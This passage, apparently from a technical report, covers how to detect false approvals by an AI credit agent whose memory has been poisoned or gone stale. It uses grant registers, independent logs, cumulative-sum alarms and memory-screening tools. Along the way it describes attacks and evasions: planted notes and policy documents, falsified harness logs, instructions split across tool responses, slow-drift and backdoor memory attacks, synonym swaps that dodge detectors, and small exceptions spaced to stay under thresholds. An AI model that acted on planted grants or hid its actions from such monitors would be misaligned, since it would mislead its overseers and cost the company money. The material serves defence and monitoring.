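The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also has no field for an approval, a grant or the author of a record. The format is still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

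OpenTelemetry leaves the content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. Where this is a concern in production, the project recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. The code that uploads the content can also add information to the span, so a company could use it to add the missing grant and provenance fields. However, that code can also change the messages before the span records them, so the record is still only the operator's own account of what the model received.

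Sampling can also leave gaps, since companies often keep only a fraction of their spans to save money. A single customer's exceptions are infrequent, so a 10% sample would probably miss most of the approvals that a planted note caused. Approval records therefore have to be complete, even if other telemetry is sampled.

### Comparing the approval with the register

A grant register is a list of permissions that managers enter through their own accounts. The agent can read the register but not write to it. Each entry gives the issuer, the action, the customer, the maximum amount, the start and end dates, and any later change or revocation. The hidden ledger in Cerruti and colleagues' benchmark served the same purpose. It was complete because the researchers wrote every grant themselves, but a company's register may have gaps.

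An ordinary program can do the checking. A language model is unnecessary, and it could be misled by the same text that misled the agent. The program works as follows:

1. Take the action, customer, amount and time from the request that reaches the billing system.
2. Apply the current written rule. If it does not require a manager's sign-off, stop.
3. Find the grant that the agent cited, and any other grant in the register for the same action and customer. If there are none, return "absent".
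4. Check the issuer of each grant. If the issuer had no authority to give it, discard it. If no grant remains, return "absent".
5. Compare the action, customer and amount with the latest version of the grant. If any of them falls outside it, return "too broad".
6. If a manager had revoked the grant before the approval, return "revoked".
7. If the end date had passed, return "expired". If the manager entered the grant only after the approval, return "absent".
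8. Otherwise, return "matched".

If step 3 finds several grants, the program tests each one, and a single match is enough. If none matches, it reports why the cited grant failed or, if the agent cited none, why the most recent one failed. The register should also count uses, so that a permission for one credit expires once it is used. Without a count, the agent could reuse an old approval in new circumstances, as the coding agents did with their saved rules.

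The following five requests all arrive on 14 September, and each exceeds the $500 limit:

| Request | What the agent relied on | What the register contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A, $800 | A memory of a standing arrangement | Up to $1,000 per credit until 31 December | Matched |
| Customer B, $900 | A memory of an arrangement for up to $1,000 | The same arrangement, which a manager lowered to $600 in August | Too broad |
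| Customer C, $700 | A memory of a temporary arrangement after a fault | Up to $1,000 per credit until 31 August | Expired |
| Customer D, $650 | A summary that mentions an arrangement | Up to $1,000 per credit, revoked on 3 September | Revoked |
| Customer E, $750 | The planted note that requests "are already approved" | Nothing | Absent |

All five approvals would look reasonable in the agent's log, because something in the context supports each of them. For B, C and D, the register contains a real grant that has changed or ended, so the likely cause is an outdated memory. The register has never contained a grant for E, but that doesn't prove somebody planted the note, since a manager could have approved the credit by phone without entering it. The context row of the approval record shows whether the note came from a manager's message or an outside email.

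A match also does not prove that the context is clean. If the planted note had been about customer A, the $800 credit would still have matched A's real arrangement, and the check would have found nothing wrong until A asked for more than $1,000.

The program reads the rule from its own copy, so neither a planted policy document nor a crowded context can change step 2. But an "absent" result is less informative when the register is incomplete. If managers forget to enter one grant in ten, about four of the credit agent's 40 or so legitimate exceptions will come back as "absent" every week. A credit based on the planted note would then be one of about five "absent" results that week.

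### Why the agent's log cannot prove that a person approved

Zhao explains why a company cannot rely on the approvals in the agent's own log for a claim such as "a person approves every external email". A company may be tempted to do so because a register takes effort to maintain.

The argument separates records written by the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, from records written by independent parties, such as a server that issues grants. Someone judging the claim applies a rule that takes these records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao calls a rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

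Suppose the credit agent's log states that the account manager approved customer E's $750 credit. This entry could exist because the manager approved the credit, or because the agent repeated the planted note. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if nobody approved the credit, and "contradicted" would be wrong if the manager did. In symbols:

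If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, then V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)) = undecidable

Here w₁ and w₂ are two possible histories, R gives the records that the rule uses, and V is the verdict of a sound rule. Zhao derives from this that if a policy requires a person to approve every action with its exact arguments, and the independent records do not show that approval for at least one action, no sound rule can classify the claim as supported. The same is true if an independent record exists but omits a necessary value, such as the amount.

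The claim that a manager approves every large credit is easier to disprove than to support. A company can disprove it by finding one large credit that the agent certainly issued and that has no grant in a complete register. To support it, the company needs independent evidence covering every credit.

Zhao illustrates this with a firm whose agent emails documents to people outside it. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance. The agent, the server that issues grants and the mail gateway each keep their own log. Four of the emails produce different results:

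- For one email, the server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash agree in all three logs, so this email met the policy.
- Another email has a confirmation from the agent's chat window but no grant. If the server's log is complete, the email violated the policy. The IETF draft likewise treats such confirmations as insufficient by themselves.
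- A third email names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict is undecidable because a missing log is not evidence of a missing approval.
- The gateway recorded a fourth email that the agent's log lacks. Several people or programs may use the account, so the logs cannot show who sent the email.

When checking an approval against a grant, the program should return "absent" only if the log is complete for the relevant period, and "undecidable" if the log was offline or has lost entries. Otherwise, a technical failure would look like a series of unauthorized approvals.

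Zhao's proof makes the strong assumptions that independent writers always record accurately and that an approval from a signed-in account always comes from its owner. A stolen password would break the second assumption and defeat the check. The proof is also about certainty and doesn't show how often agents' logs are wrong. For low-value decisions, a company could reasonably accept a log that is almost always right. That accuracy is less reassuring for false grants, which make the log wrong in exactly the cases the company is trying to catch. The emails are a constructed teaching example, and Zhao did not test the method on a working agent.

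### What independent records catch and miss

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The researchers then made one coding-agent harness falsify its own records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. A hash chain protected the records by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, which exposes later edits. All 28 false records passed verification because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

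The researchers then used a second logger, outside the harness, to record every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing this log with the harness's record exposed all 28 falsifications. The log also revealed a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, refused some of the model's tool calls without saving the calls or its refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

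In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before collecting records from 84 new runs. They altered 66 of the records and found 64 of the alterations. Their search for invented or changed content flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, they found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions they had named in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and further exemptions reduced the total to one. A company that introduces such a comparison will probably need a similar period of adjustment.

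People and models did much worse when they had only the harness's record. Three people read each record in one set, and by majority vote they identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. The most accurate model identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Reading the agent's log more carefully is therefore a poor substitute for keeping a second log.

For the credit agent, the independent records could be the billing system's log and the grant register. Comparing the billing log with the approval records would reveal credits that the agent never logged and logged credits that never reached the customer. The register would then show which of the large credits had a grant.

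An outside log can still contain false statements. Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The log of messages to the model therefore stored the false result. Only the separate log of processes exposed the change, which it did in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, a log of the model's messages would preserve the planted note's exact text, which helps an investigator, but only the managers' register could show that the note was false.

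Three other gaps remain:

- The automatic comparison skips the prompts that the harness writes, and retrieved memories often arrive in those prompts. The ledger stores the prompts, so an investigator would have to look for the note there.
- The last tool result of a run never returns to the model, so the log of messages does not contain it. For the credit agent this could be the confirmation that the credit went through, so the billing system's own log is indispensable.
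- An operator can rewrite a ledger that it controls. In the 84 new runs, the model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly, but not every provider will keep such copies.

These tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes and did not involve permissions. They show that two accounts are easier to check than one, but they give no detection rate for false grants.

### Unreliable human approvals

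The register will be incomplete if a manager approves a credit by phone and never enters the grant. The agent should not enter it on the manager's behalf, because the register would then contain the agent's own account again. It could instead send the manager a short form and hold the credit until the manager signs in and completes it. The manager should have to state in the form what they approved, because a busy manager who only has to confirm the agent's description may sign for an approval that never happened.

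Managers will record some grants late, so the register should save both the time the manager claims to have given permission and the time of entry, which the system sets itself. The check uses the time of entry. A late entry may be honest, but if late entries counted as matches, anyone with a manager's account could cover up a bad credit afterwards. Counting late entries for each manager would show whether that manager forgot a form once or is regularly late.

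Vague delegation is harder to handle, such as when a manager tells the agent to "use your judgement" for good customers. The manager did grant some authority, so marking the grant "absent" would be inaccurate, but the program has no amount, customer or date to compare. The manager has to turn the instruction into limits, for example credits of up to $800 for ten named customers until the end of the year, with a total of $5,000. The agent then doesn't need a separate approval for every credit. The email policy in Zhao's example similarly lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

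Even a timely and precise approval may mean little if the person clicked without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts asking them to allow individual commands. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high rate does not by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few larger decisions than to many small ones.

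Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making that classifier the default. The testers also might have been more careful on their own projects. The decline over a session is still a good reason to ask people less often.

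If a manager had to approve every request the credit agent handles, they could easily miss the important ones. Sending only the 40 or so exceptions would leave about eight a day. The approval screen should take the amount, the customer's recent credits and the rule directly from the company's systems, because a poisoned agent's summary could repeat the false claim. Recording how long the screen was open and how many requests the manager had already answered that day is also useful, because a "matched" result is weak evidence that anyone considered the request if it came from the fiftieth click in ten minutes.

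### Which mismatches should block an action

Zhao recommends that the mail gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. The equivalent for credits is a check in the billing system, outside the agent's control, before the credit reaches the account. Blocking would mean holding the credit until a manager decides. The choice should depend on how serious the mismatch is and how easily the company could reverse the action:

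| Result | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Matched | Let the credit through |
| Absent | Hold it |
| Revoked | Hold it |
| Too broad: different customer or action | Hold it |
| Too broad: amount above the grant | Hold it, unless the excess is trivial, such as a rounding difference |
| Expired | Hold large credits; allow and count small ones for a few days after the end date |
| Undecidable | Hold large credits; allow and count small ones until the register is available again |

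The planted note would normally produce "absent", so that result should block a credit, even though it will also catch some forgotten grants. With four such cases a week, this would cause four short delays. A revocation is a manager's explicit decision to end a permission, and the agent has no good reason to override it. A grant that expired yesterday is more likely to be awaiting renewal, and the company can take back a small account credit if necessary, so expiry need not block one. It should block actions that are difficult to undo, such as transferring money or deleting data.

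Some discrepancies do not require a hold. The company can issue the credit and count the problem if the credit matches a different grant from the one the agent cited, or if the record omits a document's date. It can also simply count the problem when a manager enters a grant late for a credit that has already gone out. These cases may point to a failing memory or a badly kept register, but each credit has a plausible basis.

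An attacker can exploit any tolerance by obtaining many small credits that add up to a large one. The company should therefore limit the total value of credits it allows under each tolerance, both per customer and overall.

If an agent writes the escalation of a held request into its memory, that entry can become a new false grant, as happened in the tests by Cerruti and colleagues. The billing system would still hold the next credit, because the entry cannot add a grant to the register.

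## Detecting a sudden or gradual rise in policy exceptions

The grant check deals with one credit at a time, and its "absent" results are ambiguous if managers forget to enter some grants. Counting exceptions over many credits can reduce that ambiguity. Customer E normally gets one exception every two and a half weeks. If E gets 12 in one week, forgotten entries are unlikely to explain the rise, and someone should check what the agent read. However, a rise shows only that something has changed, not that a particular credit was wrong. A new policy or a network failure can raise the count, as can a false grant.

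### Which rates to track

The most basic rate is the number of exceptions divided by the number of requests. The program that applies the written rule should count them, not the agent. A second useful rate is the number of exceptions divided by the number of requests above the limit. A false grant raises both rates. If a network failure triples the number of large requests, however, exceptions per request will roughly triple, but the share of large requests that bypass a manager should stay about the same.

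Four other rates cover cases that a plain count of exceptions could miss:

| Rate | What the program counts | Effect of the planted note about customer E | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals without a matched grant | Exceptions that fail the register check | Rises from a low base | Also rises when managers fall behind with their entries |
| Skipped confirmations | Approvals where the agent omitted a required step, such as checking a fault with the engineers | Probably rises, perhaps on small credits too | Misses an agent that takes the step and ignores the answer |
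| First-time beneficiaries | Credits or payments to an account the customer has never used | None, because E's usual account gets the credit | Also rises when the company gains customers |
| Disagreement with a second agent that has no memory | Approvals that the second agent would have refused or sent to a manager | Rises | Misses false content that both agents read |

First-time beneficiaries matter most when an attacker wants to redirect something, as with the false change of address that Torres and colleagues tested. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour. It gives the example of an airline-booking agent that sends a payment to a malicious address because of a normal-looking memory. According to TechRadar, the security company Forcepoint applies the same idea to the memories themselves, using a risk score that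 takes into account the sudden appearance of an unfamiliar domain, contact or supplier.

The second agent should receive the same request and the current written rule, but no memories, summaries or earlier messages. It also needs to read the grant register, because without knowing about standing arrangements it would object to most of the 40 legitimate exceptions each week. The remaining disagreements would come from false grants, missing register entries and the second agent's own mistakes. Wrongly objecting to even 1% of the 2,000 weekly requests would add 20 disagreements a week, so the company might run the second agent only on requests above the limit. A false claim in the request could still mislead it, as could a planted policy document if both agents search the same collection.

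### How large a rise to expect

A false grant can produce a large rise in exceptions or hardly any. The lowest rate at which agents followed planted notes in related tasks, as measured by Pulipaka and colleagues, was 60%. At that rate, E's 20 weekly requests would produce 12 exceptions. This assumes that E asks for a credit above the limit at least 12 times a week, as a customer might after learning that the agent approves everything. If E asks for only two such credits a week, the note can't produce more than two exceptions a week.

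Other experiments suggest a smaller effect. *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project by Arora and Menon, trained an attacker to plant memories that an agent would later retrieve. The agent retrieved the false content in 96.5% of episodes, but the attack fully succeeded in only 8.83%. The agent could look up the true value with a tool, and it often gave that value even after seeing the false one. At an 8.83% success rate, the planted note would affect about 1.8 of E's 20 requests a week. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, by Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), also found that attacks are much less effective when the store already contains legitimate memories.

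None of these experiments involved approving credits, so they give only a rough range. A monitor for the credit agent should be able to detect an increase of two exceptions a week as well as an increase of 12.

### Why the total can miss a large jump

Even 12 exceptions for one customer can be hard to see in the company's total. If each of n requests has the same probability p of becoming an exception, independently of the others, the mean and standard deviation of the weekly count are

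mean = np = 2,000 × 0.02 = 40

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) = √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3

The standard deviation measures how far a normal week's total typically is from the mean. Suppose E's exception rate rises from 2% to 60% while the other 99 customers stay at 2%. E then contributes 12 exceptions on average and the others contribute 39.6. The total of 51.6 is 11.6 above the mean, or about 1.85 standard deviations. An alarm set at two standard deviations above the mean, a common level, has a threshold of 52.5, so it would go off in somewhat less than half of the weeks.

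E's own count is much clearer evidence, since it was 12 when only 0.4 was expected. A customer with a 2% rate would almost never reach 12 in a week by chance.

Counting only exceptions without a matched grant also makes the jump clearer. Forgotten grants normally produce about four unmatched exceptions a week, with a standard deviation of about two. The planted note would raise the expected count to 16, six standard deviations above normal. The note adds almost the same number of exceptions as before, but far fewer legitimate ones obscure them. If the note produced only two exceptions a week, the unmatched count would rise by one standard deviation.

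### The cost of watching 100 customers separately

Counting exceptions separately for each customer makes a false alarm more likely, which statisticians call the multiple-testing problem. A customer with 20 requests a week and a 2% exception rate has only a 0.7% chance of three or more exceptions that week, but the company has 100 such customers. The table compares four alarm levels. The last column assumes that the note turns two of a customer's 20 requests into exceptions and that the other 18 have the normal exception rate.

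| Alarm when a customer's weekly count reaches | False alarms a week, all customers | Chance of an alarm in a week with two planted exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.5% |

An alarm set at three exceptions per customer per week would produce about two false alarms every three weeks, and one set at four would produce about one every four months. Either would detect 12 exceptions almost immediately. But two planted exceptions a week fall below both thresholds, so the alarm sounds only if the customer also has ordinary exceptions that week. With the threshold at four, detection would take 20 weeks on average.

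Tracking more rates produces more false alarms, just as tracking more customers does. If the company tracks five rates for each of 100 customers, it runs 500 tests a week, and a 1% false-alarm rate per test would give five false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the number of false alarms the company will tolerate by the number of tests. If it will tolerate an expected 0.1 false alarms a week, each of 100 tests may have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, and an alarm threshold of four meets that limit. With 500 tests, the limit falls to 0.02%. If all the rates behaved like the exception count, the company would have to raise the threshold to five and would miss even more of the small attacks. It may therefore be better to track only a few rates for each customer.

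The equal 2% rate is also unrealistic, because standing arrangements tend to belong to a few large customers. Suppose ten customers account for all 40 exceptions, averaging four each per week. An alarm at four would sound for about six of those ten every week, even though nothing had gone wrong. For the other 90 customers, who normally have no exceptions, even one would deserve attention. Each customer needs an alarm level based on its own history, and a new customer's level can be based on similar customers until it has a history.

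The company also needs to track the total. A planted policy document might produce one extra exception a week for each of 30 customers. Most of those customers would stay below an alarm set at three, but the weekly total would rise from 40 to 70, nearly five standard deviations. Grouping exceptions by rule, request type or agent version can also help, since a false grant might apply to one of these instead of to one customer. Each extra grouping adds tests, so the company should choose a small number in advance. If it searches dozens of groupings after the fact, it will almost certainly find one that looks unusual.

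### Exceptions that rise gradually

A false grant can take effect gradually. An attacker could begin by asking for a few credits, then ask for more as those requests succeed. The false content can also spread through the agent's memory without further action by the attacker. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes persistence, in which the original planted entry stays in memory, from propagation, in which later sessions write the false content into new or previously harmless entries. If the credit agent approves a credit because of the note and then saves that approval as an example, later requests have two false records to match.

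Many monitoring systems compare each week with a recent average, which detects slow rises poorly because the average rises too. Suppose the expected number of exceptions starts at 40 and grows by two a week. Once the rise has lasted four weeks, the expected count is always five above the average of the previous four weeks. Five exceptions are about 0.8 standard deviations, well within normal variation. After 20 weeks, the expected count would have doubled to 80 but would still be only five above the recent average.

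The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, instead compares each week with a fixed baseline and adds up the excess:

S = max(0, previous S + x − mean − k)

Here x is this week's number of exceptions, the mean comes from the baseline period, and k allows for ordinary variation. S starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a chosen limit h. In a normal week, x is close to the mean, so subtracting k moves S back towards zero. If x stays above the mean by more than k, S keeps growing, even when no single week looks unusual.

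For the credit agent's total, let k = 3.1 and h = 31, which are about half a standard deviation and five standard deviations. If exceptions rise by two a week, the expected values are:

| Week | Expected exceptions | Excess over average of previous four weeks | S, from fixed baseline of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 46 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 48 | 5 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 15.6 |
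| 6 | 52 | 5 | 24.5 |
| 7 | 54 | 5 | 35.4 |

The alarm goes off in week seven, though it could go off somewhat earlier or later because real counts vary. Most of the advantage comes from the fixed baseline. If the cumulative sum instead used the excess over the four-week average, it would not pass 31 until week 19, when the company would already have about 78 exceptions a week.

A common rule is to set k to half the smallest lasting rise the company wants to detect, so k = 3.1 suits a rise of about six exceptions a week. A larger h reduces false alarms but delays detection. With these settings, false alarms on the total should average about a decade apart if normal weeks are independent and keep the same mean. The test would also detect E's sudden jump to 12 exceptions, because S would gain about 8.5 each week and pass 31 in the fourth week.

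A fixed baseline has to allow for growth in requests. If the company gains customers and weekly requests rise from 2,000 to 2,200, the expected number of exceptions rises from 40 to 44. A test that still used 40 would eventually sound an alarm even though the exception rate had not changed. The company should therefore multiply the baseline rate by each week's requests. It also needs some assurance that the baseline period contained no false grants, because their effects would otherwise be part of the baseline.

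#### A cumulative sum for each customer

Two planted exceptions a week would not show up in the cumulative sum of the total, because the rise is smaller than k. A separate sum for each customer works much better. With a mean of 0.4, k = 0.6 and h = 3, the formula becomes

S = max(0, previous S + x − 1)

with an alarm when S reaches four. Two planted exceptions add at least one to S every week, so the alarm sounds by the fourth week at the latest, and after a little over three weeks on average. Across all 100 customers, there would be about one false alarm every 28 weeks. A simple weekly alarm at three takes about as long on average to find the same attack, but it can take much longer in an unlucky case and produces about 20 times as many false alarms.

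These figures again assume that every customer has a 2% exception rate. Customers with standing arrangements would need larger means and allowances. The figures also come from probability calculations, not trials on poisoned agents, so a company should run the test on its own past records before relying on it.

A patient attacker may still avoid the alarm. If the attacker plants the two exceptions only every other week, the sum partly falls back between pairs, and on expected values the alarm takes about nine weeks. If they come every four weeks, the sum usually returns to zero before the next pair. The company could use a smaller k, but more ordinary variation would then accumulate and cause false alarms. A very slow attacker gains little unless each credit is large, so the company should track the total value of each customer's exceptions as well as their number. A $20,000 credit counts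 as only one exception, which wouldn't stand out because about a third of customers have at least one in any normal week.

### When delayed attacks become visible

Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Regina published their study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences in the journal IEEE Access, according to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a news report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The colleague's article, which the South African technology site Stuff republished, lists four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

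According to the iXBT report, slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks look harmless for almost the whole task and take effect only in the last interactions. The researchers therefore recommend testing an agent over a whole sequence of interactions. They don't discuss counting policy exceptions, but their results suggest it would work better against slow drift than against backdoor triggers. A slow drift can raise a cumulative sum of exceptions before the drift reaches its full effect, as long as the early changes include some improper approvals. A backdoor attack produces no exceptions to count until its trigger appears. If the trigger then leads to a single large credit, an alarm based on frequency will probably miss it, and the company has to rely on checking that credit before it goes out.

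Some attacks also followed what the researchers call a non-monotonic pattern, in which the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at a later one before the attack developed. If exceptions rise for three weeks and then return to normal, the false record could still be in memory, so the fall is not a reason to skip the investigation. Keeping the highest value that S has reached for each customer is also useful, since the current value will fall during a quiet period.

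The available accounts describe only in general terms when the effects appeared, and an interaction in a simulated task doesn't correspond to any fixed period in a company. A company therefore can't use the results to decide how many weeks of decisions to watch. The attacks were also constructed for the study, so it provides no estimate of how often such attacks occur in practice.

### How many alarms would be real

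The value of an alert depends heavily on how common poisoned decisions are. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 decisions, about five weeks of the credit agent's work, and ten of them result from a false grant. If the detector flags 90% of poisoned decisions and 1% of legitimate ones, it will flag nine of the ten poisoned decisions and about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate ones. Only nine of the roughly 109 alerts are real, a precision of about 8%, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all decisions correctly.

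In general,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the prevalence, meaning the share of decisions that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Changing one value at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the example | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
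| 100 poisoned decisions instead of ten | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| One poisoned decision instead of ten | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

Nearly all decisions are legitimate, so most alerts come from legitimate decisions. Reducing the false-positive rate to a tenth therefore improves precision far more than finding every poisoned decision, which would barely improve it. Vendors that advertise only a detection rate omit the false-positive rate, which buyers need most.

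The same problem affects alarms for whole customers. Suppose one customer's memory is poisoned each year and either type of alarm would eventually detect it. A weekly alarm set at three would also produce about 37 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. A cumulative sum for each customer would produce about two false alarms, so roughly one alarm in three would be real. An investigator can examine three alarms a year carefully, but is likely to start dismissing them at 38.

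Nobody knows what fraction of approvals are poisoned at a company like this one. O'Flaherty reports that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely, but neither that report nor Microsoft's count of planted recommendations gives a rate per decision. False grants that arise without an attacker could be more common than attacks, since they need only a careless summary or an outdated memory. The company could estimate its own rate by fully investigating a random sample of approvals, including ones that raised no alarm. But if the rate is near one in a thousand, a sample of 200 would probably contain no poisoned approvals. Finding none would rule out a very high rate but could not distinguish one in a thousand from zero.

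Combining two checks can raise precision. In the example with 109 alerts, suppose a second check confirms all nine real ones and wrongly confirms a tenth of the false ones. That leaves about 19 alerts, nearly half of them real. The grant register could serve as this second check if managers forget one entry in ten. This calculation holds only if the two checks' errors are independent, which they may not be. If a manager agrees to a new arrangement by phone and forgets to enter it, that customer's exceptions will rise and the grants will be unmatched, so both checks will flag the same legitimate customer.

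With only 40 exceptions a week, the credit company could also have a person check each one against the register and use the alarms mainly to decide which to investigate first. A company with 40,000 exceptions a week would have to rely on alarms to choose which ones people check, so the false-positive rate would largely determine how many investigators it needed.

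## Looking for signs in stored text, stated reasons and sequences of actions

Counting exceptions can miss a false grant that leads to a single large credit. A company can also examine the text of the agent's stored records, the reasons the agent gives for an approval, and the order of its actions. Any of these could raise an alert at or before the first bad approval.

### Screening stored text with fixed rules

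The simplest way to screen a record is to check it against a list of rules. OWASP's open-source program Agent Memory Guard does this whenever an agent reads from or writes to its memory. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the program looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, for passwords and personal data, for changes to protected fields, and for records of unusual size. For values that should never change, it stores a hash of the original and checks the current value against it. For each kind of finding, the company chooses whether the program allows, edits, quarantines or blocks the record.

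The developers tested the program on 40 attacks and 15 harmless records. It caught 37 of the attacks (92.5%), including all the prompt injections and changes to protected fields, and flagged none of the harmless records. Two of the three misses were a GitHub access key and a Google access key, both slightly longer than the pattern the program searches for. The third was a record of 58,913 bytes, just under the 64-kilobyte limit. A separate check for records that suddenly grow tenfold would have caught it in normal use, but each test began with an empty memory, so the check had no earlier size to compare it with.

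These misses are easy to fix. A bigger limitation is that the test had no category for false statements. The note that customer E's requests "are already approved" is short and contains no password or command, so it would probably pass every rule. The 15 harmless records are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A program that wrongly flagged 18% of harmless records would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 15.

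Fixed rules would be more useful if the company kept each customer's credit limit in a protected field. A change from $500 to $5,000 would then produce a mismatch however the attacker worded it. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, says knowing the rules doesn't help an attacker get past this kind of check. An attacker can more easily evade searches for particular text, for example by encoding it or replacing letters with similar-looking characters. Gudur calls the current rules "a first layer".

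### Measuring how closely a record matches past requests

A planted record has to resemble future requests, or the agent will not retrieve it. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, uses this resemblance as a warning sign. The method converts each new record into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of recent requests. In its simplest form, the score is the similarity to the closest request:

s(c) = max cos(E(c), E(q)), over all recent requests q

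Here c is the new record, E(c) is its embedding, and cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The program also scores a set of harmless records and flags the new one if

s(c) > μ + κσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and the company chooses κ. If harmless records averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a κ of 2 would flag anything above 0.60. The full version also takes into account the average similarity to all recent requests, which helps to catch records written to match many requests at once.

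Gowda proves that if an attacker gradually shifts a record's embedding to lower this simple score, the record also becomes less likely to be retrieved. But attackers edit words, and changing a word moves the embedding in a jump. In Gowda's experiments, replacing words with synonyms let planted records escape detection while being retrieved almost as often. Without synonym replacement, combinations of defences caught every planted record from three published attacks and raised no false alarms.

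The credit agent has a more basic problem, because a genuine note about a standing arrangement must also resemble credit requests. "Customer A may receive credits of up to $1,000" and "Customer E's requests are already approved" could get nearly the same score. The program might flag both if the harmless set contained few notes of this kind, and neither if the set contained many. The score measures how well a record matches requests, which is unrelated to whether a manager gave the permission.

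### Attacks spread over several records

A check that reads one record at a time can miss an attack whose parts look harmless separately. InfoQ's *How CyberArk Protects AI Agents with Instruction Detectors and History-Aware Validation* gives an example in which an agent requests three pieces of data. Each is harmless alone, but in sequence they instruct the model to stop working and report that it could not find a safe. The security company CyberArk therefore gives a second model all the earlier responses from outside systems along with the new one. The software blocks the request if the second model finds anything that works as an instruction.

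CyberArk also gives its agents fake tools that do nothing. It writes the tools' descriptions to attract suspicious requests, such as attempts to extract the system's instructions, so an agent that selects a fake tool has probably received such a request. The article reports no detection or false-positive rates for either defence.

Looking for instructions works well for data that should never contain any, such as account balances, but poorly for company policies, because a real credit policy consists largely of instructions. A detector that blocked every instruction would remove the rule requiring a manager's sign-off, and would probably still miss the planted note, which only states a supposed fact.

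Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for coordinated attacks in records' metadata instead of their text. It checks whether records that the agent retrieves together have the same writers, arrived in a burst or came from similar circumstances, and sends only borderline groups to a model that reads the text. When that model had to judge records individually, Mistral-7B caught none of the poisoned ones and Llama-3.1-70B caught 31%, while the check on writers and times caught at least 93% in both cases.

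This would help if somebody planted ten notes about customer E in one afternoon, but a single note would not form a group for the program to detect. Deshmukh and Das also guarantee only an average false-positive rate below about 8.2%. If each of the credit agent's 2,000 weekly requests counted as one group of records, that would allow up to 164 false alarms a week, although the actual number could be much lower.

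The table compares the four methods. The last two columns are inferences from how each method works, not test results.

| Method | What it can recognise | Note that E's requests "are already approved" | False policy document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Memory Guard | Known attack phrases, secrets, altered protected fields, very large records | Passes | Passes if written in ordinary policy language |
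| MemSAD | Records that match requests unusually well | Might be caught, along with genuine notes | Might be caught, along with the real policy |
| CyberArk's instruction detector | Instructions, including ones split across responses | Probably passes | Caught, along with the real policy |
| MemShield | Groups of records with shared writers or timing | Passes if planted alone | Passes if planted alone |

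### Documents that look like company policy

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether existing safety classifiers recognise a planted document that looks like a compliance policy. They built a system of three agents that prepared reports from a shared document store. One agent retrieved the relevant policies, another summarised what they required, and the third wrote the report. The rules prohibited the agents from including certain identifiers, such as customer or patient numbers, but each planted document gave them an apparent policy reason to include one. The attacker needed only permission to upload a document. Each search then returned three documents from a store that held the planted one and 90 genuine ones.

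The researchers prepared 70 planted documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Some cited real regulations, others used wording matched to the agents' searches, and ten never named the prohibited identifier. A language model drafted many of the candidates from real policy material. Three people who did not know about the security study rated these drafts as if they were submissions to a company's policy collection, and the researchers kept only those that seemed plausible and raised little concern.

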